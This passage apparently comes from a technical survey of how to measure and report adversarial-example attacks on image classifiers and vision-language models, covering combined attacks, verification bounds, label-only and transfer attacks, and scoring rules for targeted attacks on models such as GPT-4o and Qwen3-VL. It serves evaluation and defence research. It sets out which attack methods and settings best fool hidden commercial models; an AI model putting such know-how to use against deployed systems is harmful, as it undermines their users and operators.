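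Researchers who run several attacks should also combine the results image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 7. Each has a success rate of 40%, but together they break seven images, so 70% is the better estimate. For distances, researchers should likewise keep the smallest one that any attack finds for each image. Choosing the attack with the best average discards the better results that other attacks found on some images. For a targeted test, all the attacks must aim at the same target class.

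### Estimating the remaining error

Proofs can bound how far an attack's result is from the true minimum, which passing every check can't do. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.9 and a proof rules out any within 0.6, the true minimum lies between the two, so the attack overstates it by at most 50%. Proofs can also bound success rates. If an attack reaches the target on 10% of images and a proof rules out every wrong class within the budget for 70% of them, the true targeted success rate is between 10% and 30%.

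On small networks, verification can find the exact size of the smallest perturbation, so researchers can measure an attack's error directly. Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill computed these distances in 2017, and Tjeng and colleagues did so later. The method is still slow, as the figures for exact solvers above show.

Faster proofs, such as those of Weng and colleagues, give looser bounds, so a wide gap between the distance proven safe and the distance at which an attack succeeds may reflect a weak proof rather than a weak attack. Mosbach and colleagues add that researchers often have to train a network specially to get a useful bound, and this training may interfere with the defence they want to test. A proof also covers only the images it was run on.

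Without a proof, researchers can compare an attack with the best of many others. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. They scored each attack by its optimality:

optimality = (c · ε₀ − A) ÷ (c · ε₀ − A_best)

Here c is the model's clean accuracy, A is the area under the robustness curve that the attack produces, and A_best is the area for all the attacks combined. Both areas extend up to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the combined attacks make the model misclassify every image. An attack that matches the combined result on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

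An attack can score high on optimality and still have a sizeable error in its mean distance. If c is 90%, ε₀ is 2, A_best is 0.6 and A is 0.8, the optimality is (1.8 − 0.8)/(1.8 − 0.6) = 83%, but the attack overstates the mean distance by a third.

No implementation reached 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 92.9% in L2 and 97.6% in L-infinity. The software mattered as much as the method. In the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute this gap to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the attack's allowance of 2,000 passes through the model before it could try smaller budgets.

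One library's implementation of the attack by Brendel and colleagues succeeded on only about 38% of CIFAR-10 images in L2, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies, so the failures almost certainly come from the software or its settings. Someone testing a new defence with this implementation could easily have attributed the failures to the defence.

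Scionis and colleagues used the same score in 2026 to compare AutoAttack with their packages of minimum-norm attacks. On 13 held-out models, the 12,000-query package matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity. AutoAttack returns no distances, so they estimated its curve from ten budgets per model. The largest difference at a standard budget was on the ImageNet model I3 in L2, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the package. AutoAttack therefore missed errors on at least 48 of 1,000 images.

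Both benchmarks count any wrong answer as a success, so they don't measure how well an attack reaches a chosen target class. They also score each attack only against the best result among the attacks they included, all of which use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of attacks can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. All 30 of their models used adversarial training, and AutoAttack's results on them differed from the package's by at most five points at the standard budgets. On "Ensemble everything everywhere", which used no adversarial training, the difference was 51 points. If a defence misleads every attack in a pool equally, each attack scores 100%, however far they all are from the true minimum.

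## What can be reported when the model is hidden or answers in free text?

Most of the attacks described so far use the model's gradients, which an outsider testing a commercial service can't compute. The service may return only a label, or limit how many images anyone can send. Many recent models also have no list of classes, because they write text about an image. Researchers can still measure success rates and distances, but the results depend on more choices.

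### Estimating a distance from labels alone

A researcher who sees only labels can start with a binary search between the original input and one that the model already assigns to the target class, as the 2019 attack by Brendel and colleagues does. In the three-class example, the model assigns the point (3, 0) to class B. On the line from that point to the original at (0, 0), the label changes at about (1.67, 0), so the first distance found is about 1.67. Starting from (0, 3) gives 1.25. Both distances are larger than the true minimum of 1.

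Moving along the boundary from there is harder without gradients, because each label gives little information about the boundary's direction. The 2017 attack by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge tries small random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without losing the target label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* takes random steps around a boundary point, reverses those that don't give the target label, and averages them all. The average points roughly in the direction of the gradient.

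The estimate is poor for large images. If the boundary is flat and the number of queries q is much smaller than the number of input values n, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about √(2q/(πn)), where 1 means the directions match and 0 means they are perpendicular. With 100 queries, the cosine is 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for a 224 by 224 colour image, so these searches often take thousands of queries per image.

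The result is an upper bound on the minimum, like any distance found by an attack. It also depends on when the researcher stops searching, so the number of queries should be reported with it. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of attacks on hidden models, found that targeted attacks needed more queries than untargeted ones and still succeeded less often.

### Trying examples made on another model

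Without queries to guide the search, a researcher can build adversarial examples on a substitute model whose parameters are known and then try them on the hidden one. The usual result is a transfer rate at a fixed budget:

(number of images built on the substitute, within ε, that the hidden model assigns to t) ÷ (number of images built)

Su and colleagues use a denominator that includes images for which the attack failed even on the substitute model. Other researchers may leave these images out, which usually gives a higher rate.

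Minimal distances measured on a substitute don't carry over to the hidden model in the same way, because a minimum-norm attack stops just past the substitute's boundary and the hidden model's boundary is somewhere else. Su and colleagues tested how untargeted examples transferred across all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack transferred worst and the one-step gradient sign method transferred best, although the one-step method is much weaker than Carlini-Wagner when the attacker knows the model. Requiring a larger logit margin helped the Carlini-Wagner examples transfer.

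Early studies found that targeted examples hardly transferred between models. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that examples built on one model rarely made a second model give the target label. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team describes building targeted examples on each of ten models and testing them on many others. The examples lowered the other models' accuracy, but almost none produced the target label.

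Su and colleagues also found that untargeted examples transferred far better than targeted ones, even though the target only had to be among the tested model's top five classes for a targeted example to count as a success. Their L-infinity budgets went as high as 0.3, or about 77 levels out of 255, and a change that large is plainly visible.

### How the substitute, target and budget change the rate

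Early attacks failed partly because they stopped too soon. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) point out in *On Success and Simplicity* that earlier work typically allowed 20 steps or fewer. They ran up to 300 steps on 1,000 images with an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 255-level scale, and raised the target's logit directly instead of using cross-entropy. When they crafted images on ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121, the targeted success rate was 29.3% after 20 steps and 72.5% after 300. With cross-entropy, it was 42.6% after 300 steps.

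The table gives their 300-step results for every pair of four networks.

| Substitute | Tested: ResNet-50 | Tested: DenseNet-121 | Tested: VGG-16 | Tested: Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% | – | 38.7% | 7.6% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 13.2% | – | 0.9% |
| Inception v3 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | – |

The transfer rate to ResNet-50 ranges from 2.9% to 43.7%, depending only on the substitute. Rates to Inception v3 are low with each of the other three networks as the substitute, but they do not show that it is robust, because Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached random targets on an Inception v3 network every time.

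No substitute model is best for every attack. Su and colleagues found that VGG networks were the best substitutes, but here VGG-16 does much worse than ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

The choice of target matters as much as it does in white-box tests. Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by the model's score for the original image. Their logit attack reached the second-ranked class on 83.8% of images and the lowest-ranked on 52.8%. Cross-entropy reached them on 89.9% and 25.1%, so a test that used only the second-ranked class would wrongly make cross-entropy look like the stronger attack. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) adds that drawing targets at random makes transfer results fluctuate because, for example, a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an aeroplane.

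The effect of the budget depends on how good the substitute is. When Zhao and colleagues halved the budget from 16 to 8, success on DenseNet-121 fell from 75.9% to 44.5% with one substitute, but only from 99.4% to 92.6% with four substitutes attacked together. With one substitute, a competing method that trains a separate image generator for each target class did better than theirs at 16 (79.6%) but worse at 8 (37.5%).

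They also tested a real service, Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to ten labels per image. They counted a targeted success if the target or a similar class appeared anywhere in the list, and an untargeted success if the correct class was missing. On 100 images, the logit attack achieved 18% targeted and 51% untargeted success. The cross-entropy attack achieved 7% and 51%, so the two attacks differed only in targeted success.

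Later attacks have raised the rates further. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that adjusting finished adversarial images in a second stage raised their success rate against VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%, for a cross-entropy attack with random targets and DenseNet-121 as the substitute. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares more than a hundred attacks, mostly with ResNet-50 as the substitute. Three of them, BSR, DeCoWA and L2T, averaged untargeted success rates between 74.0% and 76.4% over 13 models and defences. Their targeted averages were 23.6%, 23.8% and 56.6%.

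L2T reached the target on 80.5% of images for VGG-16, 41.5% for a vision transformer and 0.2% for an adversarially trained network. Its untargeted rate on that last network was 48.6%, but even the weakest attacks in the comparison reached about 40%, so the network probably makes most of those errors without any attack.

### Deciding whether a text answer reaches the target

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. It can word the same answer in many ways, so the researcher has to decide which wordings count as reaching the target. The target can also be far more specific than a class. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, counts about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words, compared with ten labels on CIFAR-10. It argues that attacks with more precise targets transfer less well.

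Researchers use several scoring rules:

- Exact match requires the answer to contain a fixed sentence. Anyone can check it, but a paraphrase counts as a failure.
- Keyword match requires some share of a list of words that describe the target image.
- Caption similarity compares the model's description of the altered image with a description of the target image, and counts a success above a threshold.
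- A judging model reads the answer and decides whether it meets a written criterion.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, scored the same attack with several of these rules. They built adversarial examples on three versions of CLIP, a public image encoder, and tried them on closed commercial models. They used 100 images, each paired with a target image and hand-written keywords such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o matched the keywords to the answers, and the researchers checked a fifth of its decisions by hand. For the similarity rule, the tested model described the adversarial image and the target image, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions. A score above 0.3 counted as a success.

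These are the success rates when GPT-4o was also the model under test:

| L-infinity budget | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All keywords | Caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 30% | 16% | 3% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 74% | 50% | 12% | 82% |
| 16/255 | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the success rate ranges from 13% to 95%, depending on the rule for counting successes. No fixed factor converts the rate under one rule into the rate under another, because caption similarity is stricter than the loosest keyword rule at 4/255 but more lenient at the larger budgets.

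The rule also changes the median distance, which lies between 4/255 and 8/255 under caption similarity but above 16/255 if every keyword must match.

Li and colleagues also report the average size of the perturbations. At a budget of 16/255, their average corresponds to an L2 distance of about 14 for a 224 by 224 image, nearly five times the customary ImageNet L2 budget of 3. As with any fixed-budget attack, this average does not estimate the smallest perturbation that would succeed.

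Some matches are probably accidental, since descriptions of two different photographs can share a word such as "person" without any attack. An older attack in the same comparison matched a quarter of the keywords on 8% of images at all three budgets, but a perturbation with a real effect should succeed on more images when the budget is larger. Scoring the answers to unmodified images in the same way would measure the rate of accidental matches.

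### Adding the target and removing the original

A model may mention the target and still describe what was really in the picture. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, therefore scored the appearance of the target and the loss of the original object separately. They ran white-box attacks on two open models, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, with 469 pairs of photographs from 102 categories. For each altered image, they asked the model in separate conversations to name the main object, describe the image in a sentence, say whether the target was present, and say whether the original object was present.

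The strict rule counts an attack as successful only if the model names the target, confirms it and denies the original, with all four answers in intelligible language. The looser success rate is the share of images for which the model confirms the target.

| L-infinity budget | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen3-VL: strict rule | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
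| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

For both models, the median distance lies between 2/255 and 4/255 under the looser rule and between 4/255 and 8/255 under the strict one. The choice of rule can also change which model looks more robust. At 8/255, Qwen3-VL does slightly better under the strict rule and Qwen2.5-VL under the looser one, although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

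The success rate also depends on the question asked. A second attack trained the perturbation to make the model answer one question with the target's name. It did better than the main attack on a test question nearly identical to that one, but worse on the other three. Under the strict rule, its success rate stayed at about 24% as the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255.

An attack can remove the original content from a model's answer without producing the target. In a test on 128 pairs of videos, a third attack at 16/255 made Qwen3-VL deny the original content in 74% of cases but name the target in only 4%. An untargeted score would count most of these cases as successes. *VisInject* (2026) scores the two effects separately, with one four-level scale for how far the answer departs from the normal one and another for how much of the attacker's phrase appears in it.

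Both studies rely on a judging model, whose mistakes affect low rates most. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. If the true success rate is 80%, the judge reports 73%, but if the true rate is 5%, it reports about 9%. A researcher who knows the two error rates, a for false acceptances and b for false rejections, can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

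Estimating a and b requires people to label a sample of answers. Zhang and colleagues did not check their judge against human labels. *VisInject* varies the order in which the judge sees the normal and attacked answers, because judges can favour one position, and publishes the stored judgements so that others can reproduce the scores.

### A defended image encoder

Many vision-language models use the same image encoder, so one defended encoder can protect several of them. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP so that its output for a perturbed image stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean image. This let them swap the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest.

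They tested the open model LLaVA with six target captions and 25 images per caption, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Every attack succeeded with the original CLIP encoder, some succeeded with encoders fine-tuned at 2/255, and none succeeded with encoders fine-tuned at 4/255. No successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

The same models look less robust under untargeted attacks. The table shows LLaVA's caption score and its accuracy on questions about images.

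| Image encoder | Captions: no attack | Captions: attack at 4/255 | Questions: no attack | Questions: attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

The defended model never wrote the attacker's caption, but untargeted attacks could still cut its performance by more than half. As with the ImageNet defences that Qin and colleagues tested against both targeted and untargeted attacks, a targeted success rate of zero can coexist with many untargeted errors. Forcing a whole caption is also hard, so the zero rate doesn't rule out smaller targeted changes, such as adding one object to the description.

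### What a low rate can mean

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success rates above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only about 2% at every budget on Phi-3.5-Vision, which it describes as highly robust. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues name a success rate that doesn't rise with the budget as a warning sign of a failing attack. The 2% may be the rate of accidental matches, in which case the attack had no effect on Phi-3.5-Vision and the model's robustness is unknown.

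Other results show how easily this can happen. The third attack tested by Zhang and colleagues scored 0% on images under the strict rule at all five budgets, while their main attack fooled the same model 38.2% of the time at 4/255. A variant that matched only part of the encoder's output scored 50.1%, so even the main attack's rate understated what an attacker could achieve. They left out LLaVA-1.5 because their main attack did not converge on it within 500 steps. Reporting the resulting rate might have made LLaVA-1.5 look robust, although the attacks in *Robust CLIP* succeeded every time on the undefended version.

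For a hidden model, a low transfer rate shows what an attacker could do at the time with the substitute models, attack and budget tested. This is useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters secret, but a better attack can quickly raise the rate. At 8/255, the best earlier attack that Li and colleagues tested on GPT-4o succeeded on 13% of images, judged by caption similarity, and their own attack succeeded on 82%. Their attack succeeded on only 5% against Claude 3.5 at that budget, but transfer tests alone can't show whether this was because Claude was more robust or because its image encoder had less in common with CLIP.
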